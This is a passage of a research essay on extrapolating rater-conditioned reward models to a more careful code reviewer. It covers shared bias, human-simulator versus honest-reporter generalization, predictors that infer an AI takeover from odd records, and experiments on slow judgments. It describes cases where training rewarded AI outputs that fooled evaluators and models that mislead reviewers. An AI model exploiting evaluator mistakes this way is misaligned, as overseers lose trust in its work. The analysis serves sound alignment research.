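Assigning different raters to different kinds of items creates further gaps in the data. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines an image model that learns to spot tumors from several radiologists, with a pediatric radiologist labeling the children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labeling the animals'. A model that ignores who labeled each scan could outperform any one of them, because it learns each kind of scan from the right specialist. But a model conditioned on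 the rater has no data on how the veterinary radiologist would judge a child's scan. And because the specialist changes whenever the type of scan changes, the model can't separate the specialist's effect on the labels from the scan type's.

A company that sends only its hardest patches to experts has this problem too. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* stresses the need for overlap among the hidden factors behind preferences. According to the paper, changing a model's architecture can only partly make up for low overlap, and controlling overlap in practice is not straightforward. The company's most direct remedy is to deliberately collect ratings for the missing combination of time and expertise. Giving twenty experts 10 hours each would take 200 expert-hours. Some of their patches would need to be chosen at random, including easy ones that experts would not normally receive.

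### Reliable raters with a shared bias

Even if the model correctly predicts the verdict a reviewer would reach after 10 hours, whether that verdict is better than a 30-minute one depends on what kind of mistakes the extra time removes.

Suppose patch A is better than patch B, and reviewers choose between them according to

P(choose A) = σ(β(Δr + b))

Here Δr is the true difference in quality, β is again the reliability parameter, and b is the shared bias, an error raters make in the same direction. A negative b pushes reviewers toward B, perhaps because B has tidier comments. With the invented values Δr = 0.5 and b = −1, the formula gives the following.

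| Reliability β | Shared bias b | Probability of choosing the better patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.77 |

Between the first two rows, the reviewer becomes four times as reliable but picks the better patch much less often, because the score they follow more consistently ranks B higher. Both reviewers do worse than the 50% expected from a coin flip. If expertise or time only raises β, conditioning the model on a more expert or more patient overseer makes it assign a higher probability to the wrong answer.

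Ordinary reward models assume that raters have no shared bias. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each output has a fixed true score, and that each rater adds a personal bias to it and picks the output with the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between a rater's two biases is an independent draw from a standard logistic distribution. That distribution is symmetric around zero, so the biases favor neither output on average. If most raters lean the same way, the center of the distribution shifts by some amount b, and the model learns Δr + b instead of the true difference in quality, Δr. The learned scores also absorb any constant for the amount of noise.

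Averaging many judgments has the same limit. Cunningham lists five ways an AI system that imitates people could outperform them. The first is removing noise, since the error of an average guess is never larger than the average error of the guesses, and another is combining specialists. He thinks these two are enough to beat the average person, and even the best single person. To beat whoever is best on each question, a model would need something else, such as better prior assumptions than people have or access to knowledge that people use but can't state. Correcting a mistake that everyone makes falls in this harder category. Cunningham had no clear example of a language model that outperformed people because of better priors.

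The proposal works best if deliberation moves b toward zero. Suppose b is −1 for quick reviewers and −0.6 for slower ones, with β at 1 for both. Then 38% of the quick reviewers and 48% of the slower ones choose the better patch, so a majority of each group prefers the worse one. If the model continues the trend until b reaches zero, it predicts that 62% would choose the better patch. No method that reweights or averages the existing reviews could produce a majority for the better patch.

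That result depends on b rising above −0.5, where the predicted majority switches to the better patch. If careful reviewers have a permanent bias of −0.55, the share preferring the better patch levels off at 49% and the worse patch keeps winning. The shape of the curve matters even more here than in the accuracy example, because a small difference in where it levels off changes which patch wins.

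Reliability and bias can also change together. If slower reviewers have β = 4 and b = −0.6, they choose the better patch 40% of the time, barely more than the quick reviewers' 38%, and the company might conclude that extra time doesn't help. But if even more time brings b to −0.2, the figure rises to 77%. Accuracy can therefore stay nearly flat while bias shrinks, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would stop too early.

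The reviews alone determine only the combined log-odds, not β, Δr and b separately. In the favorable case, the log-odds moved from −0.5 for quick reviewers to −0.1 for slow ones. The same numbers would arise if B were the better patch by 0.5, nobody were biased, and reliability fell from 1 to 0.2 as reviewers got tired. The quick reviewers would then be mostly right and the slow ones close to guessing. Continuing the trend gives A a probability of 62% in the favorable case but 50% in this alternative.

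### Telling errors from preferences

This ambiguity is an instance of a more general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study programs that try to infer what a person wants from what the person does. They describe the person with two functions. The reward function R measures how good each action is by the person's own standards, and the planner p turns that reward function into behavior, mistakes included. If π is the person's behavior in every situation, the pair (p, R) explains it when p(R) = π.

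For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior when given that reward function. One example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behavior. So even a program that can predict everything a person will ever do can't infer what the person wants from that alone. Whatever the program then does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behavior makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

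Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that several absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. In one, the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake. Flipping the sign of both functions gives another pair, (−p, −R), that explains the same behavior and is about as simple as the original. For a code reviewer, this pair describes someone who wants insecure websites but is very bad at getting them.

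They conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behavior that observation can't supply. For the company, π is the verdict on every patch under every time limit. Even a complete record of 10-hour verdicts would be consistent with long reviews either removing mistakes or adding them, so the company has to assume that more time moves a verdict closer to what the reviewer really wants.

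This result doesn't refute the proposal, because accurately predicting a 10-hour reviewer's verdict doesn't require splitting it into a preference and an error. The result applies when the company treats that verdict as better than a 30-minute one. That assumption is very safe for a leaked password, but much less safe for a short story or a moral question, where someone who thinks for ten hours may talk themselves out of a sound first reaction.

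The simplicity part of the argument is also weaker than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is more complex, and their reasons are informal. If human behavior comes from something like wants and imperfect planning, the sensible explanation might be among the shortest too. A similar argument would suggest that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe, and most people would not accept that. But this reply doesn't rule out the sign-flipped pair, which is just as simple as the sensible one.

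People infer each other's wants all the time. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* attributes this to assumptions that humans share because they evolved together. For example, programmers building a filter for clickbait, roughly defined as material that people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see, can label examples well enough because their own assumptions about other people are mostly right. But the essay warns that these assumptions are a collection of makeshift products of evolution with no neat definition, so extending them to new situations will probably go wrong and require more patches. Asking a reward model to predict the judgments of a reviewer unlike any in its data is such an extension.

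Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much modest assumptions reduce the problem. They simulated agents that moved around small grids collecting rewards, some with built-in biases such as shortsightedness or overconfidence, and trained a neural network to infer both the rewards and how the agents planned. Planning with the inferred rewards earned an average of 86.4% of the maximum reward when the network started from the assumption that the agents were close to optimal, and 2.6% when it did not.

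The network that started without the assumption nevertheless predicted behavior better. On new grids with the walls moved, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the network that had inferred the rewards well. These were toy problems with no people in them, but the result suggests that any test that scores a reward model only on predicted verdicts, including the top-of-range test, may favor a model that has inferred the rewards less well.

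Shah and colleagues also gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, without assuming that the agents were close to optimal. It reached 89.5% on the remaining tasks, compared with 79.7% for the same kind of network when it modeled every agent as rational apart from random noise. The gain from learning the biases was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate neural network. With an optimal agent, an exact planner reached 98.1% and the network reached about 87%.

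The company can imitate the version with known rewards by planting flaws of known severity in some patches. In the formula for P, the log-odds equal βΔr + βb, a line in Δr with slope β and intercept βb. For pairs of patches whose true quality differs by 0.5 and by 2, a reviewer with β = 1 and b = −1 will have log-odds of −0.5 and 1, respectively. Those two points determine the line, and therefore both β and b. By repeating this at 2, 10 and 30 minutes, the company would learn whether longer reviews shrink the bias or only make reviewers more consistent, and which reviewers are just getting tired.

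To use those estimates on real patches, the company must assume that reviewers make the same kinds of mistakes on them as on patches with planted flaws. Shah and colleagues make the corresponding assumption about their agents and call it strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. The planted flaws are also ones that somebody at the company already knew how to create and recognize, while the 10-hour reviewer is supposed to find flaws that nobody there knew how to create and recognize.

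## What a model would compute when asked for an unseen overseer

The reward model may already have information about some of the flaws that nobody at the company can find. For example, if the company built it from a large language model, the training text could include a bug report about a library that a patch depends on. The model may or may not use that information when asked for a 10-hour verdict, depending on what it learned from the reviews. Two very different functions can fit those reviews equally well.

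### Two functions that fit the same reviews

The company hopes that the model learns something like

V(x, a) = T(x) + E(x, a)

Here V is the predicted verdict on patch x by a reviewer with attributes a. T(x) is the model's best estimate of whether the patch is sound, and E(x, a) is the error such a reviewer makes, which shrinks to zero as the attributes improve. But the model might instead learn a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe:

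V(x, a) = H(s(x), a)

In this function, s(x) is everything about the patch that a person could find and understand, and H is the conclusion that a person with attributes a draws from it. A person with better attributes makes fewer mistakes and overlooks fewer clues, but s(x) stays the same.

Suppose people can find every flaw in the company's reviews if they look long enough, as with the login patch, whose approval rate fell from 90% to 50% as reviewers took more time. Both functions can reproduce those rates, and both may predict very few approvals at 600 minutes. Then the AI system writes a patch that calls a library function which, on one type of server, produces session numbers an attacker can guess. The language model's training text includes the bug report, but no reviewer has heard of it, and the code looks ordinary. The truth-based function predicts that a reviewer with 10 hours would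 reject the patch, while the human simulator predicts that the reviewer would approve it, even with 1,000 hours.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a formula for a person who reasons perfectly from what they observe:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

In this formula, q is a question, ω is the person's observation, and O(s) is what they would observe if the world were in state s. The person works out how likely each state is given ω, then answers accordingly. They are never hasty or careless, but they still give the same answer in two situations that look identical to them. With more time, a reviewer can run more tests, which can change ω, but this helps with the library bug only if one of the tests uses the right type of server.

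### What training would favor

One reason for hope is that if better raters' judgments converge on the truth, the truth may be the simplest description of where those judgments are heading. Christiano and colleagues find this kind of generalization plausible at first sight. A human simulator needs a whole model of what people believe and how they reason, while an honest reporter only has to locate each human concept in what the AI system has already computed. The honest reporter may also need less computation, because it can reuse the system's conclusions instead of simulating the person's reasoning from scratch.

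Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample to each point. The model of a person stays the same size however large the AI system grows, while translating the system's concepts into human ones may get more complicated without any obvious limit. At some size, simulating the person becomes simpler than translating. The argument about computation holds up better, but it fails if the reasoning problems in the training data are easy enough for the simulated person. They could not rule out that some cleverly chosen dataset would make honesty take less computation than simulation.

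Conditioning a reward model on the rater removes part of the truth-based function's advantage in simplicity. To predict that 70% of 10-minute reviewers will approve a bad patch, even that function has to represent what those reviewers overlook, so it must include much of the human model. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* suggests changing the training process so that the complexity of honest answers is offset by how much they narrow down the possible models of the human. A similar offset could occur here without any change to training, because reviewers are often right and an estimate of whether a patch works helps predict their decisions. But it disappears for flaws that no reviewer ever finds, and those flaws matter most.

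Besides rater mistakes, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a less obvious pressure that favors the human simulator. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and predicting which wording a person would choose requires a good understanding of how that person thinks. A reward model that outputs only a score avoids this pressure, but it returns if the company also has the model predict reviewers' written reasons.

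One remedy for rater mistakes, from the discussion of *A problem and three ideas*, is to collect pairwise judgments and keep only those where the better answer is beyond doubt. That would remove most of the errors, but also most of the difference between 2-minute and 30-minute reviews. The company needs some mistakes in its data because it is trying to learn how mistakes decrease with more review time.

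The Alignment Research Center has replied to a very similar proposal, which several people entered in its contest for ways of getting honest answers from AI systems. In the Center's notation, H(n) is the nth in a series of increasingly careful overseers whose judgments eventually become correct. A developer trains a model on H(1) to H(N) and hopes that it generalizes to the truth. The Center objects that the model may instead learn H(M) for some M larger than N. This overseer is better than any in the data, but a clever enough plan can still fool it. Training does not favor the truth over H(M) if H(M) is simpler and faster to compute.

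The company could look for evidence of which function its model computes. Christiano and colleagues consider having whoever sets a trap provide the label. They imagine a camera system with 100 software vulnerabilities that a person might think of. An attacker exploits vulnerability 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A model that simulates the observer would contradict the attacker's label, so training would correct it. But a model that simulates someone who checks all 100 would match the attacker's labels and still miss the library bug, which isn't on anyone's list.

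The company might learn more from a series of closely related cases. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until the tenth screen goes up between two frames. A human simulator reports a theft nine times and then says that the diamond is safe, although the tenth theft is almost identical to the ninth. The company could plant one flaw in ten patches and hide it a little better each time. If the predicted 10-hour verdict flips to approval when the last visible clue disappears, the model is probably simulating a person. The Center doubts that a general training rule can exploit such jumps, because it is hard to define when two worlds are nearly the same, but the company would know that its patches are nearly the same because it planted the flaws.

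### A 10-hour entry that means something else

Attaching n to each judgment keeps the model from learning a single H(M), because it must also reproduce the early overseers' mistakes. The Alignment Research Center expects a model trained this way, called a rater-conditioned reward model, to fail differently. The simplest way to do well at every n is probably to model the process that produced the data and predict its output given n. If that process never produces a particular value of n, the most likely explanation for seeing that value may be an accident.

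With h standing for the possible explanations of an entry, the prediction becomes

P(v | x, entry = 600) = Σₕ P(v | x, h) · P(h | entry = 600)

Suppose the model has learned from other firms' logs that one review in 100,000 actually takes 10 hours, while one in 1,000 is logged as 10 hours because the reviewer looked at the patch for ten minutes and left the page open overnight. About 99% of 10-hour entries then come from pages left open. If 70% of 10-minute reviewers and 8% of real 10-hour reviewers would approve the login patch, the model predicts 69% approval. That is correct for a review logged as 10 hours, but the company wanted the 8% figure for reviewers who actually spend 10 hours.

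Recording active work separately from elapsed time rules out the possibility that the rater simply left the page open. The next most likely explanation then becomes the model's best guess, such as a typing error or an invented test record. Asking for more impressive attributes can make this worse. In 2026, a record of a reviewer who read 40,000 lines and made no mistakes might well come from an AI tool. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues consider a person who operates the SmartVault with a skill no human has. The best explanation of that data might be that someone has killed the operator and a more capable AI system has taken over.

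The alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, considered this problem for a more ambitious request, asking a language model to predict one of his own research posts from 2050. The model has to generalize far beyond existing writing, or the post will contain nothing new. But if it generalizes too well, it may conclude that AI will have taken over the world by 2050. It would then predict a post written by an AI pretending to be him, presumably to influence the reader. Nobody knows how much room there is between generalizing enough and generalizing too much. He thinks asking for a post from the near future is much safer.

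He distinguishes this from simulating researchers in a stable environment where no takeover happens. A prompt only conditions on text, so the model infers which worlds would contain such a document. To make it simulate a different world, someone would have to change its internals. The company's request has the same weakness, since entering 600 in the time field conditions on a record and doesn't set how long anyone works.

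Specifying that no takeover happens may not be enough. If the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to avoiding a takeover, the worlds without one may mostly be worlds where an asteroid or a nuclear war came first, and few of them may contain researchers working in peace. Wentworth still considers predicting future research the best of the simple ideas for alignment. He advises anyone forced to use it to start with dates not very far ahead and read the results before going further.

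One reply is to simulate the researcher in a loop, where each round starts on the same date and the researcher has no memory of earlier rounds but has a written record of all previous work. The model never has to predict the distant future, and the real researcher can occasionally check its predictions. The company could similarly simulate twenty 30-minute reviewers in a row, each reading the notes of those before. Each review would stay within the observed range of times, but the last reviewer would have to read nineteen sets of notes, which is outside the range of observed experience.

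Another reply is that an unlikely condition need not be hard for a model to handle. A particular sequence of rainy and dry days over a month may have a probability of one in a billion, yet a model can describe a world in which it happened. By that standard, a 10-hour code review is an easy condition. Such reviews are rare mainly because they are expensive, and people do spend days auditing software. The same reply includes the caveat that a sufficiently odd pattern can suggest that somebody arranged it, and a record with every attribute at its maximum is such a pattern.

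Another commenter pointed out that the model's output will affect the future it is predicting, so some predictions could be self-fulfilling. Wentworth agreed and said he had deliberately left this out because it is complicated. A reward model has a smaller version of this problem, since the patches it scores highly are the ones later reviewers see.

### Training against the predicted score

Even a model that interprets the request correctly will make errors that training can exploit. Suppose the verdicts of real 10-hour reviewers, expressed as scores, have a standard deviation of 1, and the system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 patches. With a perfect reward model, the chosen patch would score about 3.2 on average. The company's 30-minute score differs from the real 10-hour verdict by an error with a standard deviation of 1, mostly because 30 minutes is too short. Its 600-minute score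 is extrapolated, so its error has a standard deviation of 2.

| Score used to choose the patch | Predicted score of the chosen patch | Real 10-hour score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 600 minutes, extrapolated | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The extrapolated score looks much better, but selecting by it gives a worse patch. These figures assume that errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, in which case harder selection still improves quality somewhat. If a few patches have enormous errors, or if the system finds one trick that works everywhere, harder selection can lower real quality.

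Training a system against a human simulator rewards it for finding outputs that would fool the human. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects cases in which training rewarded behavior because evaluators were mistaken about it. In an early case, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and people who thought it had succeeded rated it well. More recently, language models have misled evaluators who had little time or expertise to check their answers and programs. A simulated reviewer with 10 hours to check the work would be harder to fool, but the system could make far more attempts against it than against a person.

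The company can limit the damage by selecting less aggressively. If the system samples at random from the best-scoring tenth of patches that people write, no kind of bad patch can become more than ten times as common as it is among all their patches. In a related method, the company puts a score at the start of each training example, so that the system learns what patches with each score look like, and then requests a score that is high but that people still reach regularly. The system then produces a variety of ordinary good patches instead of the one that best exploits the raters. This lowers quality somewhat, because the system has to learn to write patches of every standard, and the protection weakens as the requested score rises. With an extrapolated overseer, the company can check how often people's patches reach a given predicted score, but not whether a real 10-hour reviewer would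 agree with that score.

### Whether enough thought leads to one verdict

For some questions, there may be no single 10-hour verdict for the model to predict. Suppose raters judge a chatbot's answer about assisted dying. One spends five hours reading accounts by terminally ill patients, then five hours on the concerns of disabled people who fear pressure to die. Another reads the same material in the opposite order. They may judge the answer differently because what they read first affected how they understood the rest. If the two orders are equally common, and 80% of raters approve after the first but only 20% after the second, a model conditioned only on time spent will predict 50%, which is wrong for both groups.

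On a familiar view in ethics, something is good for a person if they would value it given full information and time to reflect. This explains how people can be wrong about their own values, and it resembles what the company wants from its predicted overseer. But information alone doesn't settle how to weigh two things a person cares about. Some experiences also change people's values without giving them false information, and it is hard to say whether such a change is insight or manipulation if the only standard is what the person ends up believing. Longer imagined reflection also makes the person less like the one whose judgment the company wanted.

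Somebody therefore has to choose the procedure. If people choose it using their current preferences, they can't discover that their preferred way of reflecting was a poor one. Using the preferences they would have after reflection requires a procedure for that reflection too. Adding time doesn't end this regress, because someone given 20 hours could always find fault with a 10-hour review. Christiano's notion of considered judgment avoids an arbitrary time limit by requiring a stable answer, but a person could have more than one stable answer to the same question.

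The best reply is that many questions don't require this much precision. Nearly all reasonable ways of informing a reviewer will lead to the same verdict on a patch that publishes customers' passwords. Christiano and colleagues limit their own problem similarly, and ask only that an AI system avoid unambiguously wrong answers to straightforward questions. Whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake is a straightforward question, but they would accept either answer if someone had replaced its atoms one by one over many years.

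This defense of the proposal works better for security flaws than for short stories or moral advice. The company can measure the difference within its observed range by giving 30-minute raters the same material in different orders. When the order changes the verdict, it is better to leave the case to people, because averaging over orders is itself a choice about values. Some raters would object to averaging because they care how they reach a decision.

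### Modeling what the rater believed

Lang and Forré propose using information about raters to model what the actual rater believed about the output, rather than to predict a better rater. They then apply the rating to that belief. When someone praises the robot hand because they think it has grasped the ball, the developer learns that the person values grasping.

In their theory, an output has features, such as vulnerabilities or simplicity, and each feature has a fixed value to the rater. The output's true worth is the sum over its true features, λ, while the rating is the sum over the features the rater believes it has, ε:

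true worth = Σ λᵢRᵢ, rating = Σ εᵢRᵢ

Rᵢ is how much the rater values feature i. If the developer knows ε, they can treat the ratings as equations, solve for R, and apply the solution to λ. One of Lang and Forré's examples has four blocks of code. The table lists the features a reviewer believes each block has, along with invented ratings.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
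|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Block 4 contains a vulnerability that the reviewer missed. The ratings imply that validity is worth 2, simplicity 1 and a syntax error −2, but they contain no information about vulnerabilities, so a function that rewards vulnerabilities would also fit the ratings. If the reviewer notices a vulnerability in a fifth block that otherwise has the same features as block 4, and rates it −3, then a vulnerability must be worth −5. The true worth of block 4 can then be inferred to be −3, not 2, without the reviewer reexamining it.

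This could handle the library bug without a 10-hour reviewer, because the company only needs to learn that reviewers dislike vulnerabilities, including ones they would never find. It also fits well with rater attributes, because a 2-minute and a 30-minute reviewer may want the same things and differ only in ε. Their written reasons are evidence of what each noticed.

Somebody has to supply both ε and λ, which is difficult. Lang and Forré show that the developer can do without the exact belief model if another model can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows, and if the ratings are varied enough to leave no ambiguity. They tentatively suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. This part of their work is theoretical, and it depends on whether the representation of "vulnerability" tracks real vulnerabilities or only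 those a person would recognize. If it tracks only the latter, a human simulator could reappear inside λ.

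## Experiments that vary people's time, tools and expertise

The figures so far for how reviewers improve with time and skill have been invented. Real ones come from experiments that gave people questions with known answers and varied how long they had, what they could consult or how much they knew. Most of these experiments are only analogies to rating AI outputs, and none gave people much more than half an hour per question. The Ought and Oxford project is the closest to the proposal because it also trained models to predict people's slow judgments.

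### The pilot round

The project had two rounds, with different participants, questions and time limits. Evans presented the first, a pilot, at a machine-learning workshop in 2017. For each of the pilot's two tasks, the team recruited 250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and prepared 500 questions. In the Fermi task, participants made rough estimates, such as whether a bushpig weighs less than 99 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the other task, they judged whether political statements were true. They could use a search engine, and the team treated the verdicts of professional fact-checkers as the truth.

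Participants gave a probability under each of the four time limits. These were 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds for Fermi questions and ranged from 20 to 540 seconds for political claims. Evans reports that accuracy rose from 59% at the shortest limit to 79% at the longest on Fermi questions, and from 56% to 65% on political claims. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 51% and 52%, respectively.

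Evans's labels for these figures, "mean of quickest judgment" and "mean of slowest judgment", are ambiguous. The team may have scored every judgment and averaged the scores, or averaged everyone's probabilities on a question and scored the average. In the second case, the figures are scores for small crowds, which tend to be more accurate than their individual members. The pilot data also overrepresent accurate participants, because after the first ten questions only people who had been right at least 70% of the time could continue.

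The improvement on political claims disappears if answers are scored by squared error, which takes confidence into account. Squared error is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. It tended to fall with time on Fermi questions, though only for the more accurate participants, and to rise on political claims. Participants became much more confident with time, and squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who always answers 50% has an error of 0.25. Someone who always answers 0% or 100% has an error of 0.21 if they are right 79% of the time, but 0.35 if they are right 65% of the time. A model that learned from the political judgments and extrapolated to longer times could predict judgments that are very confident but only slightly more accurate.

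Much of the improvement on Fermi questions probably came from people forming an opinion at all. They mostly answered 50% with 5 seconds and 0% or 100% with 320 seconds. Reversals were less common, and the proposal needs them if longer reviews are to change which output wins. On political claims, participants moved from one side of 50% to the other in 12% of cases in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the last. The Fermi figures were 13%, 13% and 6%. Each political time limit was three times the previous one, so a method that assumes the same reversal rate at every tripling would have predicted about twice as many reversals in the last period as occurred.

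The two curves from the earlier accuracy example give different forecasts for political claims. Accuracy rose nine points over three triplings of the time limit. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach about 76% at 10 hours, but if it had already leveled off, it would stay near 65%. Evans reports that even the best fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds, which favors the lower figure. But few participants used all of the longest period, so accuracy may have leveled off only because online workers lost interest in the claims. The fact-checkers may have researched the claims for hours, but the team used their verdicts as the answer key, so it can't be used to measure their own accuracy.

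With a fixed budget of human work, the pilot's models predicted the correct answers better when the team collected a mixture of quick and slower judgments than when it collected mostly the quickest ones. This supports collecting at least some longer reviews, although 500 questions per task is a small sample. The budget also included correct answers, each counted as seven minutes of work, so this comparison tested learning from a few good labels and many poor ones, not extrapolating beyond the best labels.

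### Predicting slow judgments in 2018

For the second round, Evans and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media. They had struggled to find a payment scheme for Mechanical Turk that discouraged people both from answering 50% to everything and from looking up the Fermi answers. Each question now had three time periods. For Fermi questions, participants had 15 seconds for a quick judgment, another 60 for a medium one and another 180 for a slow one. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The team collected 18,577 Fermi judgments from 619 people and 7,974 political judgments from 594, but the median participant answered only five questions in each task.

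The models had to predict individual slow judgments that the team had held back. The team also removed many slow judgments from the training data, to imitate a project that could collect only a few. In the version that removed the most, 90% of the participant-question pairs kept only the quick judgment, 7% kept the quick and medium ones, and 3% kept all three. These are the squared errors for some of the methods.

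| Method | Fermi, nothing removed | Fermi, heavy removal | Political, nothing removed | Political, heavy removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Average slow judgment, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
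| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

The hierarchical regression pools everyone's judgments on a question and fits how they change with time. It ignores the question's wording and who made each judgment. Compared with always predicting 50%, the regression reduced the error on Fermi questions by 29% with all the training data and by 17% after much of that data was removed. On political claims, it reduced the error by only 10% and 7%.

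Two of the methods had access to the correct answers. One predicted that everyone would become certain of the truth, and it did much worse than always predicting 50%, because many people were still unsure or wrong after a few minutes. The other used the correct answer to predict the average slow judgment for true questions or for false ones, and it did much better. On Fermi questions with nothing removed, the regression beat even this second method without access to the answers, presumably because other people's judgments showed which questions were hard or misleading. Rewarding a model for predicting slow judgments accurately would therefore favor a human simulator.

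The study didn't test extrapolation. Even after the team removed much of the data, the training set contained slow judgments made under the same time limit as those in the test, and the same people and questions could appear in both. The study was also a weak test of predicting how a person's first reaction changes, because the models usually had to predict a person's slow judgment without knowing their quick one. For each slow judgment in the test, the team removed the same person's quick judgment on that question 80% of the time, and always removed their medium one.

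To test predictions at the top of the range, the team would have had to remove the last 3% as well. Evans and his collaborators published the data and code, so someone could still run this test. A current language model would make much better use of the questions' wording than the 2018 models did, but it may also have been trained on the fact-checks. It could then predict slow judgments by shifting everyone's judgments toward the known verdict, and its success would be poor evidence that it could predict what people conclude when no one has published the answer.

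The data were even less useful for predicting the effect of skill. The team ranked participants by their performance on a random half of the Fermi data, then compared their performance on the other half. They couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally accurate. A model conditioned on the participant could therefore have learned little about skill, and would have had almost no trend to extrapolate to someone better than the best participant. Most people gave so few answers, though, that the team could easily have missed real differences.

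Ought's *Progress update* (2018) reports that two team members also tried to predict slow judgments by hand from the training data. They found it very difficult and did about as well as simple models, which suggests that the algorithms weren't missing anything obvious. The project had taken about 400 hours of one researcher's time for "relatively little scientific gain", and Ought put further work on hold. Evans and colleagues recommend that another attempt use a task where each extra bit of work slightly improves the answer, with many more judgments per person and answers that contain more information than a probability. Code review might meet the first requirement, since a reviewer who reads one more file may find one more flaw.

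### Instructions to think longer

Psychologists have run larger experiments on deliberation. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, gave 1,706 people twelve statistical problems, most of which had a tempting wrong answer. In one, people read that Linda is a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

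The experiment assigned instructions at random instead of imposing time limits. Only the group told to answer at once was supposed to hurry.

| Instruction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer | 58.9% |
| Try to win a $0.50 bonus for a correct answer | 60.6% |
| Reflect deeply, then answer | 61.6% |

Rushing lowered accuracy by 6.7 points compared with the ordinary instruction, while reflecting raised it by only 2.7. The gain from reflecting was barely statistically significant, and only after adjusting for three tests of reasoning and numeracy. If Lawson and colleagues had compared only the rushed and reflecting groups, they would have found a 9.4-point difference and might have credited all of it to reflection. The company with the code patches could make the same mistake. If its reviewers are too rushed at 2 minutes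 to do their normal work, most of the improvement at 10 or 30 minutes may come from no longer being rushed, and further hours wouldn't repeat that gain.

Differences between people were larger. The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions with tempting wrong answers, and each additional correct answer was associated with about 9.5 percentage points higher accuracy in the main experiment. People who got none right averaged 42.0%, and those who got all three right averaged 70.4%. Lawson and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that reflection caused the better answers, because education or temperament might make people both more reflective and more knowledgeable.

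Another 235 participants answered every problem twice, first immediately and then after reflecting. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 59.0%, compared with 61.6% for people who gave only a considered answer. The 2.6-point gap is in the direction we would expect if an early answer makes people reluctant to change their minds, but it is only slightly more than one standard error. Therefore, collecting several judgments from the same person, as Ought did, doesn't seem to distort the later ones by much, at least on problems like these.

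Lawson and colleagues think extra time mainly helps people who already know the rule that solves the problem. With time to reflect, someone who knows that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone may notice the mistake about Linda, while someone who doesn't know this may just compare her with the stereotype more carefully. To measure who knew the rule, they asked an easier question at least a day earlier, about whether a woman's car is green, has Bluetooth speakers, or both. People who knew the relevant rule tended to answer better, and the results suggest that knowing the rule and being disposed to reflect helped more together than either did alone.

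They also cite a 2020 experiment by Enke and others, who offered people in Nairobi about a month's salary for correct answers. Participants worked on the problems for substantially longer, but success rates barely changed on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, the Cognitive Reflection Test, the rate rose from about 35% to 48%. Most people know enough arithmetic to solve at least one of its questions, so extra effort could help.

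In the formula with β and b, a mistake people make because they don't know a rule counts as a shared bias that more time won't remove. Some other biases also seem insensitive to time. According to *Judging fast and slow*, time pressure doesn't increase the truth effect, which is people's tendency to believe statements they have seen before. If raters prefer a claim in an AI system's answer because it is familiar, a few more minutes may not weaken that preference. Their judgments would then show no trend toward the correct answer for a model to extrapolate.

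### Half an hour with a search engine

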